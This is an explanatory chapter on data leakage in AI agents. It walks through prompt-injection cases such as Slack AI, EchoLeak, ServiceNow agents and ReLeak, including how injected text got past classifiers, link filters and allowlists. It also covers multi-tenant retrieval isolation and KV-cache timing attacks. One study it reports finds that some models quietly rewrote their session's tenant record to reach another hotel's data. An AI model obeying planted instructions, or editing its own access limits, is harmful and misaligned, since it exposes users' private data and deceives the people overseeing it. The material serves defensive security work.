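Information can reach the wrong reader because a rule is missing or someone misjudges the audience. An attacker can also cause this deliberately by writing something the agent will read. Suppose the line Gia plants in the meeting notes is an instruction to look up the company's total salary costs and put the figure into the web address of a picture on her website. Dana then asks the agent, in a private conversation, to summarise the notes. The model treats Gia's line as part of the task, so the agent queries payroll with Dana's login and adds the picture to its summary. When Dana's browser tries to load the picture, the site's log records the full address, including the figure.

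Dana asked an ordinary question, and she may read everything the agent looked up. The most Gia can gain is whatever Dana may read and Gia may not:

P(Dana) \ P(Gia) = {payroll, forecast}

The sign \ means the first set without the items in the second. An outsider who can only email Dana has no rights, but could gain the notes as well.

Microsoft describes the same pattern with a malicious email. The sender can command the system as if they were the user, and the system searches with the user's credentials. Willison (2025), a software developer who blogs about these attacks, says they become possible whenever a system combines access to private data, exposure to hostile text, and a way to send data out. Without a way to send data out, Gia's line achieves little, because the salaries appear only in Dana's private summary, which Gia can't read.

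### Slack AI, August 2024

Slack AI answered questions by searching the messages in a company's Slack workspace. In PromptArmor's *Data Exfiltration from Slack AI via Indirect Prompt Injection*, a security company showed how one member of a workspace could use it to obtain another member's secret:

1. A developer stores an API key, which is a password for a program, in a private channel with no other members.
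2. The attacker creates a public channel, invites nobody, and posts a message there that contains an instruction.
3. The developer asks Slack AI for the key. The search returns both messages, because it covers all public channels, including those the developer never joined.
4. Slack AI follows the instruction. It answers with a false error message and a link to log in again, and the link's address contains the key.
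5. The developer clicks the link, and the attacker's server records the key.

The developer would have had trouble finding out what went wrong. Slack AI cited only the developer's own private channel as its source, and the attacker's message did not appear on the first page of search results.

PromptArmor reported the flaw on 14 August 2024. Five days later Slack replied that the evidence was insufficient, because the information in PromptArmor's first video had been posted in a public channel, which any member can search. Slack called this "intended behavior". It described the search correctly but did not address the attack, in which the public channel held only the instruction and the key was private. PromptArmor published its findings on 20 August, and Slack released a patch the same day. Slack (2024) said that the attack required an account in the same workspace and "very limited and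 specific circumstances", and that it had no evidence at that time of unauthorised access to customer data. It did not explain what the patch changed.

On the day of PromptArmor's report, Slack AI also began to search uploaded files. PromptArmor had finished its tests by then, but thought it highly likely that the instruction could also work from a file. In that case the attacker wouldn't need a Slack account, because an employee could download a PDF with hidden text and upload it to Slack without noticing the text.

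### EchoLeak, 2025

EchoLeak required neither an account nor a click. Aim Labs, now part of the security company Cato Networks, found the flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, and *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability* (Ravia, 2025) explains how it worked. The content author could be anyone able to email an employee. When the employee later asked Copilot about an ordinary subject, Copilot retrieved the email along with internal documents. An instruction in the email made Copilot put the most sensitive information from its context into the address of an image, which the employee's browser loaded automatically.

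The information could come from the employee's mailbox, files or Teams chats, or from earlier in the same conversation. Copilot had used the employee's access to retrieve it. Ravia compares the email to a program with few rights that reaches protected files through one with more rights, which is another example of the confused deputy problem.

Microsoft had several safeguards in place, and the researchers got past all of them:

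- A classifier screened incoming text for injected instructions. The email read like a request to its human recipient and never mentioned AI, so the classifier let it through.
- A filter removed outside links from Copilot's answers, but it missed a less common way of writing them.
- The web page could load images only from approved domains. One of these belonged to a Teams service that would fetch other addresses on request, so the data went out through Microsoft's own service.
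- Copilot normally names its sources. The email asked its reader not to refer to it, for compliance reasons, and Copilot complied.

"Zero-click" means that the employee didn't have to open the email or click on anything, but they had to ask Copilot a question that made it retrieve the email. To make retrieval more likely, the researchers used one long email that covered many subjects an employee might ask about, such as parental leave or the arrival of new staff.

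*EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) says that Aim Labs reported the flaw in January 2025 and that Microsoft fixed it on its own servers in May, a month before the public disclosure. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), Microsoft rated the severity of the flaw, catalogued as CVE-2025-32711, at 9.3 out of 10, while the US National Vulnerability Database rated it 7.5. Ravia writes that Microsoft confirmed no customers were affected, but other accounts say only that Microsoft knew of no exploitation.

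Reddy and Gujral also call EchoLeak the first known case in which someone weaponised prompt injection to take data from an AI product in real use. That goes too far, because the Slack AI demonstration and another attack on Copilot came earlier. *Trust No AI* (2024) describes the Copilot attack, in which an email made Copilot search the user's inbox and hide the results in a link. Microsoft learned of the flaw in February 2024 and fixed it that July. Both earlier attacks needed a click, so Ravia's narrower claim, that EchoLeak was the first without one, is easier to defend.

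### ServiceNow's cooperating agents, late 2025

In November 2025 AppOmni described an attack in which the data never left the company's own system. Everyone involved was who they claimed to be, unlike in AppOmni's later attack on ServiceNow's chatbot, which used a false identity.

ServiceNow's agents can find one another and pass on work that they can't do alone. AppOmni set up two of ServiceNow's ready-made agents. One reads and categorises support tickets, and the other can read, create and change records. Only an administrator could use either agent. An employee who could create tickets but couldn't read anyone else's then opened a ticket. Its description contained an instruction to copy in the text of another ticket, with the help of other agents if necessary.

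When the administrator had the first agent work on that ticket, it brought in the second agent, which read the protected ticket and copied its contents into the employee's own ticket, where the employee read them. In other tests, AppOmni got agents to send data out by email and to give a malicious user the administrator's role. ServiceNow's protection against prompt injection was on throughout.

In AppOmni's account, both agents were ordinary and ran with the administrator's rights, because ServiceNow's agents run by default with the privileges of whoever started the interaction. The second agent supplied tools that the first lacked. TechRadar's *Second-order prompt injection can turn AI into a malicious insider* describes the attack differently, as malicious agents with few privileges recruiting agents with more.

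ServiceNow told AppOmni that all of this was intended and updated its documentation. Aaron Costello, who led the research, told The Hacker News (2025) that this "isn't a bug in the AI" but expected behaviour under certain default settings, which he considered alarming. ServiceNow is right that each part did what its designers had planned. But it automatically grouped agents in the same chat channel into a team and let them discover each other, and a customer who accepted the defaults might not have known that the agents could work together.

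Since ServiceNow didn't change the product, customers have to protect themselves. AppOmni recommends putting agents with powerful tools in separate teams and requiring the user to approve each action that changes a record or sends an email. Both measures would probably have helped. The agent that read the ticket couldn't have found the agent that edits records if they had been in separate teams. If approval had been required, the administrator might have wondered why categorising one ticket involved copying another. AppOmni described only its own tests, not a real attack.

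### Cases from 2026

The newest case is again in Microsoft 365 Copilot, and again comes from the team behind EchoLeak. In December 2026 Simonovich (2026), in *ReLeak*, presented three ways for an email to take data from Copilot without a click. The setting was the same as before: an unread email from outside, an employee's ordinary request, and the employee's access to mail, chats and files. The three attacks differed in how the data got out, as Pravda.ru's *Ваш рабочий ИИ молча пересылает секреты* describes:

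- Copilot put the data into an image address, and Microsoft's search engine Bing relayed the request to the attacker's server.
- Copilot saved a file containing a link with the data in it. Microsoft's background software fetched the link one to eight minutes after the conversation ended, although nobody had opened the file.
- Copilot ran code that sent the data out directly, from an environment that Microsoft's documentation said had no outgoing network access.

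The researchers reported these attacks between 29 July and 20 August. Microsoft closed the three routes on 17 September, 11 November and 15 November. The researchers knew of no real attacks using these routes, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *Cato AI Labs details three ReLeak zero-click attacks on Microsoft 365 Copilot* (2026).

In three cases found by the security company Varonis, the attacker's text arrived in a link. Copilot accepted a prompt as part of a web address, so when a user clicked the link, Copilot treated the attacker's text as the user's request. The attacker didn't need Copilot to retrieve a document, but Copilot still used the user's access to serve the attacker. One of these attacks, *Reprompt*, affected only the consumer version of Copilot. The Hacker News' *Researchers Reveal Reprompt Attack Allowing Single-Click Data Exfiltration From Microsoft Copilot* (2026) explains that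 Copilot kept fetching new instructions from the attacker's server and could continue after the user closed the chat. Harper, in *This Copilot Exploit Bypasses Safeguards, Steals Data, Even After Chat Is Closed*, dates the report to August 2025 and the patch to 13 January 2026.

The attack in *SearchLeak* (Taler, 2026) reached the business version of Copilot the same way and could take emails, meeting details and login codes. SC Media's *SearchLeak vulnerability allows data theft from Microsoft 365 Copilot Enterprise* reports that it could also take files in OneDrive and SharePoint, and that the data left through an image request relayed by Bing. Microsoft lists the flaw as fully mitigated. The consumer version had another flaw, CoSnitch, which could give an attacker access to the user's Gmail, Google Drive and calendar if the user had connected them. TechRadar's *Experts manage to hack Microsoft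 Copilot by continually asking it questions* reports that a web page that Copilot summarised could also add the attacker's instructions to Copilot's permanent memory for that user, where they remained even after the user changed their password.

In 2025 researchers demonstrated a similar problem in ChatGPT with an attack called ShadowLeak. An email with hidden text caused ChatGPT's Deep Research agent to search a connected Gmail account and send what it found to an outside address. In January 2026 a variant called ZombieAgent exploited ChatGPT's connections to other apps.

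Checkmarx reports that injected formatting could send data out of Google's Gemini through image requests, and that Microsoft's Copilot Chat had the same weakness. Embrace The Red's *Copirate 365 at DEF CON* describes a 2026 attack that sent data out of Microsoft 365 Copilot through a type of web request other than image requests. PromptArmor's *Copilot Cowork Sandbox Bypass Gives Attackers Remote Control* describes another 2026 case, in which a malicious "Skill", an add-on for Microsoft's agent Copilot Cowork, let its author send commands to the agent and receive any data the agent could reach.

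| Case | Where the attacker's text was | Data within reach | Route out | Response | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft 365 Copilot, 2024 | Outside email | User's inbox | Clicked link | Fixed July 2024 | *Trust No AI* |
| Slack AI, 2024 | Public channel | User's private channels | Clicked link | Fixed August 2024; no evidence of misuse | PromptArmor; Slack |
| EchoLeak, 2025 | Outside email | User's mail, files and chats | Image, through Teams | Fixed May 2025; no known misuse | Ravia; Reddy and Gujral |
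| ShadowLeak (ChatGPT), 2025 | Outside email | User's Gmail | Request from OpenAI's servers | Fixed August 2025 | *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* |
| ServiceNow, 2025 | Support ticket | Tickets an administrator may read | The attacker's own ticket; email | Vendor called it intended and changed its documentation | AppOmni |
| Reprompt (consumer Copilot), 2026 | Link | User's personal data | Requests to the attacker's server | Fixed January 2026; no reported misuse | Harper |
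| ZombieAgent (ChatGPT), 2026 | Content from connected apps | User's connected apps | Series of prepared addresses | Disclosed January 2026 | The Hacker News |
| SearchLeak (Microsoft 365 Copilot), 2026 | Link | User's mail, files and calendar | Image, through Bing | Fixed | SC Media; Microsoft |
| CoSnitch (consumer Copilot), 2026 | Link; web page | User's chats and connected apps | Request to the attacker's server | Fixed | TechRadar |
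| Copirate 365 (Microsoft 365 Copilot), 2026 | Injected text | Data available to Copilot | Web request other than images | Catalogued as CVE-2026-24299 | Embrace The Red |
| Copilot Cowork, 2026 | Add-on | User's mail, files and chat history | Gap in the isolated environment | Disclosed 2026 | PromptArmor |
| ReLeak (Microsoft 365 Copilot), 2026 | Outside email | User's mail, files and chats | Image through Bing; saved file; code | Fixed September and November 2026; no known misuse | Pravda.ru; AIAIAI.FYI |
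| Gemini and Copilot Chat, undated | Injected formatting | Data in the conversation | Image | Disclosed | Checkmarx |

The table lists only a selection of these attacks. Willison's blog alone had 41 posts on them around the end of 2025. Microsoft's products fill most of the rows, but that may be partly because security companies examine them so often, and the count is therefore weak evidence of which vendor is safest.

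### Demonstrations and real losses

In all of these cases, researchers showed that the attacks worked, but none is a confirmed theft of a customer's data. Most of the companies that found the flaws sell protection against such attacks, but the vendors' fixes and ServiceNow's confirmation are good evidence that the flaws were real.

It is harder to know whether criminals used any of these flaws first. Slack AI and Copilot could answer without citing the attacker's message. In ShadowLeak, the data left from OpenAI's servers, so the user's browser and their employer's monitoring might not have recorded it. Vendors can search their own logs, so a statement from Microsoft or Slack is stronger evidence than a customer's impression that nothing happened. But a vendor that finds no evidence of an attack hasn't ruled one out, particularly if the flaw was open for months.

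Agents have already shown employees information they shouldn't have seen, but People Matters' *Microsoft Copilot could expose confidential layoff plans to employees* attributes those cases to excessive permissions, the oversharing problem described earlier.

### Why checking permissions does not stop it

In the example with Dana and Gia, the company's software can run every check described so far, and all of them will pass. Dana's identity is genuine. She may read payroll, so the payroll system correctly returns the data. She is also the only reader of the summary, so even the audience rule permits salaries in it. But Gia chose the query and received the result, and no system checked her rights.

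How much Gia can gain still depends on whether the query runs under the requester's permissions, the agent's own or the joint rule. But all three rules apply in the same way even when someone else's words prompted the query.

The audience rule could have stopped the ServiceNow attack if the software had also applied it to records that agents write. The employee could read the ticket that received the copied text but not the ticket it came from, so the agent should not have copied the text. The rule doesn't work as well for links and images, because a website's owner isn't on any membership list. To cover links and images, the software has to treat every outside address as a reader with no rights.

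A stricter approach would treat the author of anything the agent reads as a requester. Once the agent had read Gia's notes for Dana, it could use only P(Dana) ∩ P(Gia), which contains just the notes. That would stop the attack. However, an outside sender has no rights to company data, so an email from a customer would prevent the agent from opening any internal file to answer it. Information-flow controls try to keep the protection without blocking so much useful work.

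### Blocking links and images

Blocking the channel through which data leaves can stop a leak even when the model doesn't recognise the attack. *Trust No AI* reports that when Amazon's business assistant, Amazon Q, had this problem, Amazon took the simplest approach and stopped showing links. The drawback is that users can no longer click through to a source.

Most products block only some links and images, and researchers keep finding others that get through. Microsoft (2025) lists the "deterministic blocking of known data exfiltration methods" among its defences. Deterministic means that ordinary software enforces the block every time, but the block covers only known methods. EchoLeak used an approved Teams service. SearchLeak used Bing, and ReLeak used Bing again within a few months of SearchLeak's disclosure. Embrace The Red found that Microsoft restricted another type of web request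 less tightly than images. Approving a whole domain is risky if any service on it will fetch outside addresses.

ZombieAgent shows that a model can leak data even if it is barred from writing new addresses. The attacker supplied a fixed list, with one address for each letter, each digit and the space, and had ChatGPT spell out the data by visiting the matching addresses in order. A six-digit login code takes six visits. To prevent this, the software has to restrict which sites the agent may visit, even when the agent sends them no visible data.

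Chat channels need one more precaution because Slack and Discord automatically fetch links to display previews, so a link that the agent posts can leak data before anyone clicks it. Willison (2024) passes on advice from the researcher Johann Rehberger that developers can switch off previews for the messages their apps post to Slack. Switching off previews wouldn't have helped ServiceNow's customers, whose data went into an ordinary ticket. To prevent that leak, the company would have to restrict where agents may write.

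### Excluding outside content

The EchoLeak and ReLeak emails would have had no effect if Copilot had never retrieved email from outside the company. Reddy and Gujral report that Microsoft's patches added options to restrict Copilot's use of outside communications in certain contexts. They acknowledge that Copilot may then miss relevant information. For someone in sales or customer support, it would miss most of the messages they need help with.

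This fix depends on the attacker being an outsider. In the Slack and ServiceNow cases, the attacker was a workspace member or an employee, and Gia is a contractor the company invited. If Slack had searched only channels the user had joined, it would have excluded the attacker's empty channel, but not a message in a channel that both people used. Outside text also loses its label easily. When Ben uploads a supplier's PDF, the system may record him as the author and treat the PDF as internal from then on.

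A company could block outside content only in tasks that involve sensitive data. Dana could have one agent that summarises email but can't open payroll, and another that works with payroll but never reads email. This is the same idea as AppOmni's separate teams, and it works as long as the agents can't send each other messages.

### Marking where text came from

The agent can also keep the outside text and label it as untrusted. *Defending Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks With Spotlighting* (Hines, Lopez and colleagues, 2024) describes a Microsoft method that marks the untrusted parts of the model's input so that the model can read them without treating them as instructions. For EchoLeak, Reddy and Gujral similarly suggest putting tags around outside content and giving the model a standing instruction never to follow commands inside them.

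Marking takes little effort and the agent loses no information, so a company has few reasons not to do it. But how well it works depends on the model. In the experiments on role confusion, models often went by the style of a passage and ignored the tags around it, which suggests that a well-written email could have the same effect. Microsoft counted Spotlighting among its defences in July 2025, and ReLeak still worked a year later. Microsoft's defences as a whole were therefore not enough, though Spotlighting may not have covered the paths ReLeak used. Microsoft advises developers to expect that some attacks will succeed and to combine several kinds of protection.

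The marks are more dependable when ordinary software uses them. If the program records that a task has included text from outside, it can refuse to load images in the answer or ask Dana before it opens payroll, even if the model noticed nothing suspicious. It can also list every message that went into an answer. In the Slack and EchoLeak attacks, the model's citations left out the attacker's message, but a list kept by the program would have included it.

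## How are customers kept apart when they share one agent?

A software vendor can run one agent for many customer companies, called tenants. Suppose the vendor of the budget agent has fifty tenants, including Dana's employer and its main competitor, and keeps all their documents in one system. The rules between tenants are simpler than those between colleagues, because two companies usually share nothing except general material such as the vendor's help pages. But a leak between tenants does more damage, since Dana's forecast could go to a rival. A search without the right filter is enough to cause such a leak, even if nobody has planted an instruction.

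### How the agent finds documents

An agent that answers questions about a company's documents usually relies on retrieval. The vendor's software splits each document into short passages, called chunks, and turns each chunk into a vector, a long list of numbers. Texts with similar meanings get vectors that are close together. When Ben asks about travel spending, the software turns his question into a vector too, finds the nearest chunks (often five or ten), and adds them to the model's context.

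The distance between two vectors has nothing to do with who owns the text. The competitor's travel forecast may be closer to Ben's question than anything his own company wrote. Arceo and Narsing (2026), in *Securing the Agent*, call this the relevance-authorisation gap. For a question q from user u, they define secure retrieval as a search that returns only

{ d : relevance(q, d) > θ and P(u, d) = permit }

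where d is a document, θ the minimum relevance, and P(u, d) the decision of the access policy. An ordinary search applies only the first condition.

Arceo and Narsing tested what happens without the second condition. They created three invented tenants with 100 documents each and had users of one tenant search for another's documents 300 times. Without an access check, 98% to 100% of these searches returned at least one forbidden chunk, compared with none when the check was on. The check added about 19 milliseconds, while the model took several seconds to answer.

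The 98% figure comes from users who were looking for forbidden documents, so it does not describe ordinary questions. It counts what the search returned, whether or not the model repeated it. The test gave every document the right owner and every user the right identity, so a working filter should produce the zero. A vendor has to get both right to expect the same result. *Burn-After-Use for Preventing Data Leakage through a Secure Multi-Tenant Architecture* (2026) reports a similar outcome for three simulated departments, where no attack prompt obtained another department's data.

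### Separate indexes, partitions and filters

A search index lets software find nearby vectors quickly. A vendor can give each tenant a separate index, divide one index into partitions, or store all tenants' chunks together and label each one with its owner.

| Arrangement | Isolation | Cost | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate index or search service for each tenant | Strongest | Highest, with many stores to manage | The program sends a request to the wrong tenant's index |
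| Partition for each tenant | Strong, if every request must name one partition | Moderate | The program names the wrong partition |
| One shared index with a filter | Depends on the filter in every query | Lowest for many small tenants | A query without the filter searches everyone's data |

Microsoft's *Design a secure multitenant RAG inferencing solution* advises vendors with many small customers against giving each one a separate store, because of the cost, the management work and the limits of the service. (RAG, or retrieval-augmented generation, means answering with retrieved text.) Microsoft's *Design patterns for multitenant SaaS applications and Azure AI Search* describes a compromise in which the largest customers get their own search service and the smaller ones get separate indexes within a shared service.

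Partitions limit the damage from a programming mistake. Pinecone's *Implement multitenancy* says that every read or write targets exactly one partition, called a namespace. Using the wrong namespace can therefore expose one tenant's data, while omitting a filter in a shared index exposes every tenant's. Partitions can also be cheaper to search. A reply on Pinecone's forum, in *Multi-tenancy strategies in Pinecone*, says that the price of a query depends partly on how many records the database scans.

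In a shared index, one customer's documents can affect the order of another's search results even when the filter keeps those documents hidden. Microsoft warns that its search service calculates relevance from statistics for the whole index, such as how often a word occurs. If the competitor uploads thousands of documents about travel, the order of Ben's results could change.

Each customer still needs access rules within its own data. For example, Ben isn't allowed to read payroll. *HoneyBee* (Zhong, Lentz and colleagues, 2025) found that a separate index for each role took up to 27 times the storage of one shared index, because a document that several roles may read must be copied into each of their indexes. Its design, which copies only some documents, answered queries up to six times faster than searching the shared index and filtering the results afterwards, and used 1.4 times the storage.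 The 27-fold figure is a poor guide to the storage needed for a separate index per customer, because customers have few documents in common.

### Why the filter has to come before the ranking

With a shared index, the software can remove other tenants' chunks before it picks the ten nearest, or afterwards. Filtering afterwards can leave almost nothing. With fifty tenants of equal size, Dana's company owns 2% of the index. If relevance is unrelated to ownership, the ten nearest chunks include this many of the company's own, on average:

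10 × 0.02 = 0.2

The probability that they include none at all is

0.98¹⁰ ≈ 0.82

So the agent has nothing to read for about four in five questions. It hasn't leaked anything, but it may tell Dana that her company has no travel forecast when the company has several.

The software could fetch more results and then filter them, but it would have to fetch 500 to end up with ten on average. In *Don't Stir the Pot! Authorized Vector Data Retrieval via Access-Aware Indexing*, Han, Chakraborty and Mehrotra (2026) use the same ratio in their cost model. They multiply the search effort by the number of vectors in the index divided by the number the user may read, which is 50 here. HNSW, a common search method, normally keeps a list of candidates five to ten times as long as the number of results it needs. For ten results, the list would grow from 50–100 candidates to 2,500–5,000.

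The assumption that relevance is unrelated to ownership is often too pessimistic. If Ben asks about a project that only his company has, its documents will probably rank first. It is more realistic for companies in the same industry that all keep travel policies and quarterly forecasts. Arceo and Narsing measured the effect with a database that could filter only afterwards, and fetched five times as many chunks as they needed. The table shows recall, which is the share of the five correct chunks that the search found:

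| Chunks in the index | Recall |
|---|---|
| 100 | 1.000 |
| 1,000 | 0.100 |
| 10,000 | 0.010 |
| 50,000 | 0.002 |

The filter still blocked every forbidden chunk at every size. A vendor that tested only for leaks would have found nothing wrong.

Microsoft's documentation recommends filtering early by default and warns that its strictest form of late filtering can return no results. OpenSearch's *Filtering vector search results* says that late filtering may return far fewer results than the program asked for.

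Early filtering can also make searches slower and less accurate. According to Microsoft's *Add a filter to a vector query in Azure AI Search*, a search may take longer when few items pass the filter, because it may have to go through more of the index. AWS re:Post's *How metadata filter selectivity affects recall in Amazon S3 Vectors* describes searches that still return results under a narrow filter but are less likely to return the right ones, so the drop in quality can go unnoticed. For a small tenant, the software can avoid this by comparing the question with every chunk the tenant owns. Han and colleagues found that this simple scan beats HNSW on small collections, which is another reason to give small tenants their own partitions.

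### "My order" under someone else's number

Filters work only if the software applies them for the right customer. Consider an online shop with a support agent. Lena logs in and writes, "Where is my order? My customer number is 4417." That number belongs to Omar. The shop's developers have given the agent this tool:

```
get_orders(customer_number)
```

The model copies 4417 from Lena's message into the request. The program runs the request with the shop's own service account, which can read every order, and the agent shows Lena what Omar bought and where he lives. Lena may have mistyped her number. An instruction to show customers only their own orders wouldn't help much, because the conversation contains no evidence that 4417 isn't hers.

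The developers should remove the customer number from the tool and have the program take it from Lena's login session:

```
get_my_orders()
find orders where customer = customer in the session
```

Lena can still ask about a particular order. The tool can accept an order number as long as the database query also requires the order to belong to the customer in the session. If she enters Omar's order number, the query finds nothing. The agent should then give the same reply as for a number that doesn't exist, or Lena could find out which order numbers are real.

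Microsoft's guide recommends passing the user's verified identity through every step of the request. It also recommends putting the data stores behind a software layer that selects the tenant, so that no other code can query them directly. AWS describes a similar design in which a signed token carries the tenant's identity to the search service. The signature matters because the person sending a request, and not only the model, can supply a false identity. Sample code in Cloudflare's *Build per-tenant search* reads the tenant from a field in the incoming web request. This is safe only if the vendor's server fills in that field, since anyone who sends a request directly can enter another company's name.

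Could the shop keep the customer number as an argument and check it against Lena's login? For Lena that would work, because her login covers only one account. It works less well for someone with access to several. Suppose an accountant looks after both Dana's company and the competitor. Baig, Gillani and colleagues (2026), in *The Stochastic Deputy*, describe what a misled agent could reach for such a person p:

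Reachable(p) = ⋃ Rows(t), for every tenant t in E(p)

E(p) is the set of tenants that p may access, Rows(t) is the data of tenant t, and ⋃ combines the data of all tenants in the set. If the accountant is preparing a report for Dana and the model selects the competitor instead, the check still passes because the accountant may access both tenants' data.

### Removing the tenant from the tool

Baig and colleagues tested this in 373 trials with eight model configurations. The agent worked on hotel bookings for a user who could access three hotels but was working on one. In one set of trials, the user gave an ordinary business reason, a comparison between properties, and asked for another hotel's figures:

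| How the tool selected the hotel | Trials | Agent tried to reach another hotel | Another hotel's data returned |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model named it, and the server checked the user's access | 41 | 26 | 26 |
| The same, plus an instruction never to retrieve another hotel | 33 | 0 | 0 |
| The session set it, and the tool had no such argument | 56 | At least 24 | 12, none through the tool |

The server's check stopped none of the 26 attempts in the first row, because the user was entitled to all three hotels. Whether these were leaks is debatable, since the user asked for the comparison and had the right to read both sets of figures. In many companies, the agent would have done its job. The result matters where a company wants to limit a session to one customer, as the accountant's clients probably would.

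The instruction worked in all 33 trials, but the true failure rate could still be as high as about 10%. Without any instruction, the models behaved very differently. Claude Opus 5 requested the other hotel's data in all 18 of its trials, while three versions of GPT-5.6 declined in all 15 of theirs. A vendor that relies on the model to refuse would have to retest after each model update.

Removing the tenant argument from the tool stopped the agent from naming another hotel in its calls. But Gemini 3.1 Pro, in 11 of 13 trials, and GPT-5.4-mini, in one of 13, changed the stored record of which hotel the session covered and then used the tool normally. Neither model told the user in any of these trials. The test kept the record in an ordinary file that the agent could edit. The company's real system puts it in a signed token, which the agent can't alter without invalidating the signature. The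 vendor therefore has to take the tenant out of the tool's arguments and also keep the session's record where the agent can't rewrite it.

These results come from one hotel system, which the researchers' own organisation runs, and some models had only a couple of trials. The central finding depends less on the numbers than the others do, because a model can't fill in the wrong tenant if the tool has no field for it.

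### Mistakes in ordinary code

Even when the model has no part in the decision, developers have many chances to make mistakes. With n tools and m tables of customer data, they may have to add the tenant filter in as many as n × m places, and a missing filter produces no error message. Baig and colleagues recommend applying the filter in one place below all the tools, preferably in the database itself, so that no developer can forget it.

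Their audit of the hotel database found that correctly filtering one table may not be enough. About two fifths of the links they checked between tables crossed from one tenant to another at least once. The worst link did so in 15.72% of rows and led to a shared register with names and telephone numbers. A booking tool that filtered the bookings but followed this link without a second filter could have shown staff at one hotel personal details held by another.

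Another fault, which better model training also would not have fixed, was in the code that read tenant numbers from a user's token. The code accepted digits from other scripts, such as Arabic-Indic numerals, and converted them to ordinary ones, so the software could have treated two group names that looked different to an administrator as the same tenant.

### Asana's connector, 2025

Asana makes software that companies use to organise projects. On 1 May 2025 it released a Model Context Protocol (MCP) server that let customers query their Asana data from a chatbot. On 4 June it discovered that the server could show one customer's data to another.

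The security company UpGuard (2025) quotes Asana's notice to customers that the bug "could have potentially exposed certain information from your Asana domain" to other users of the server. The exposure was limited to projects, teams, tasks and similar items within the permissions of the person using the connector. Security Boulevard's *SaaS Security Alert* (2025) lists comments and uploaded files among the data at risk. Lyons reports in The Register that Asana took the server offline from 5 to 17 June.

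Asana estimated that the bug affected about 1,000 customers. Mashable's *Asana bug in AI feature may have exposed data to other users* (2025) puts Asana's total customer count at more than 130,000, so the estimate is under 1% of them. Mashable also reports UpGuard's view that the bug appears to have existed since the release, which would mean about five weeks of exposure. It is unclear from Asana's wording how many people saw another company's data.

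No attacker was involved, and Asana described the cause as a bug in its server. None of these accounts mentions a model error. If a chatbot requested a user's open tasks and the server returned another company's, the data would leak even if the model summarised it correctly. Lyons found no details of the coding error in Asana's incident report, so outsiders can't tell whether a filter was missing, the server mixed up two users' sessions, or the cause was something else. The shared secret in ServiceNow's chatbot connections was also an ordinary software fault.

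### Caches, conversations, logs and trained models

Besides a search index, many systems keep customer data in a response cache, which stores finished answers so that the model doesn't have to run again for a repeated question. If the cache looks up answers by the question alone, Omar's answer to "Where is my order?" will go to Lena when she asks the same thing. Some caches also match questions that are similar in meaning, which makes mix-ups more likely. The software can prevent these mix-ups by including the customer's identity in every lookup. *Systematization of Knowledge* (2025), a review of security in systems that use MCP, notes that some frameworks label cached items with a tenant ID for this purpose.

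ChatGPT had a fault of a related kind on 20 March 2023, long before it could work as an agent in a company's systems. According to OpenAI's *March 20 ChatGPT outage*, the company used Redis, a fast data store, to keep copies of user information so that it didn't have to consult its main database each time. The fault was in redis-py, the open-source code that connected OpenAI's servers to Redis. It worked like this:

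1. One user's request went to Redis over a connection that many users shared.
2. The server cancelled the request after sending it but before collecting the reply.
3. The reply stayed on the connection.
4. Another user's request went out over the same connection, and the server collected the first user's reply.

Usually the leftover reply was the wrong type of data and caused an error. Occasionally it was the right type, and the second user received the first user's information. A change OpenAI made that day greatly increased the number of cancelled requests, which made this more likely.

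A Redis bug in ChatGPT showed some users the titles of other people's conversations. The Hacker News' *OpenAI Reveals Redis Bug Behind ChatGPT* (2023) quotes OpenAI as saying that the first message of a new conversation may also have been visible. During a nine-hour window, the bug may have exposed payment details of 1.2% of active ChatGPT Plus subscribers, including names, email and payment addresses, card expiry dates and the last four digits of card numbers. The language model did not cause the error. A server can guard against such mix-ups by storing the owner's ID with each record and checking that it matches the current user's before showing the record.

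Stored conversations need a similar check. Arceo and Narsing warn that software may save retrieved text as part of a conversation and reuse it later without checking the user's rights again. If the accountant works on Dana's budget in the morning and uses the same conversation for the competitor in the afternoon, Dana's figures are still in the context. The software should start a new conversation when the tenant changes, and check access again at each turn in case the accountant has lost it. Sharing memory among colleagues at one company raises separate problems, but tenants rarely have a good reason to share any with each other.

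A vendor's logs are easy to overlook because customers never see them, but they may contain full questions, retrieved chunks and answers from all fifty companies. An agent that helps the vendor's engineers diagnose faults could then read data from every tenant, even if the search index is perfectly separated. *Burn-After-Use* treats shared logging as a separate leakage route, which its test of attack prompts did not cover. The vendor can record which documents the agent used without copying their text, or keep a separate log for each tenant.

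If a vendor fine-tunes one model on all its customers' support conversations, the model may later reproduce a customer's details. Filters can't solve this problem because the details no longer have a label showing which customer they belong to. Arceo and Narsing exclude this from their guarantee and say that full separation would require a model for each customer, which they consider too expensive at scale. A cheaper solution is to leave customer data out of the training and supply it only through retrieval.

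### Guessing a prompt from response times

Data can also leak between tenants through response times, even if the system never sends anyone the wrong text. When a model reads a prompt, it calculates intermediate results for each token, called keys and values, which servers often save in a KV cache. If a later prompt begins with the same text, the server reuses the saved results and the answer starts sooner.

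If tenants share the cache, one of them can test a guess about another's prompt by timing the reply. Suppose every prompt to the shop's agent begins with the same standing instructions, followed by the customer's name and city. An attacker who knows the instructions sends them with a guessed name. A fast reply suggests that someone with that name used the agent recently. The attacker then keeps the name and tries different cities.

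Guessing in stages makes this practical. If the unknown text has m parts with c plausible values each, the attacker needs at most

m × c

guesses when each part can be confirmed separately, and up to cᵐ when only the complete text can be. With four parts and 100 values each, that is 400 guesses compared with 100 million.

*Governing the KV Cache* (2026) traces the first demonstration of such an attack on language models to 2024. Another attack from that year reconstructed prompts that followed a fixed template, one field at a time, much as in the shop example. *Systematization of Knowledge* reports experiments that recovered "large portions of other users' queries". *Mirage* (2026) cites an audit of commercial AI services in which outsiders could sometimes tell from response times that a service had reused the cached beginning of a prompt. A prompt recovered from a support agent may contain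 retrieved records as well as the customer's question.

The attack is harder in practice because the attacker has to send guesses while the victim's text is still in the cache, and other traffic on the server also changes response times. *Characterizing Contention-Induced Reliability Collapse in KV-Cache Timing Side Channels* (2026) studies how that traffic makes the attack less reliable. A busy server may therefore offer some protection, but a vendor can't count on it when traffic is low.

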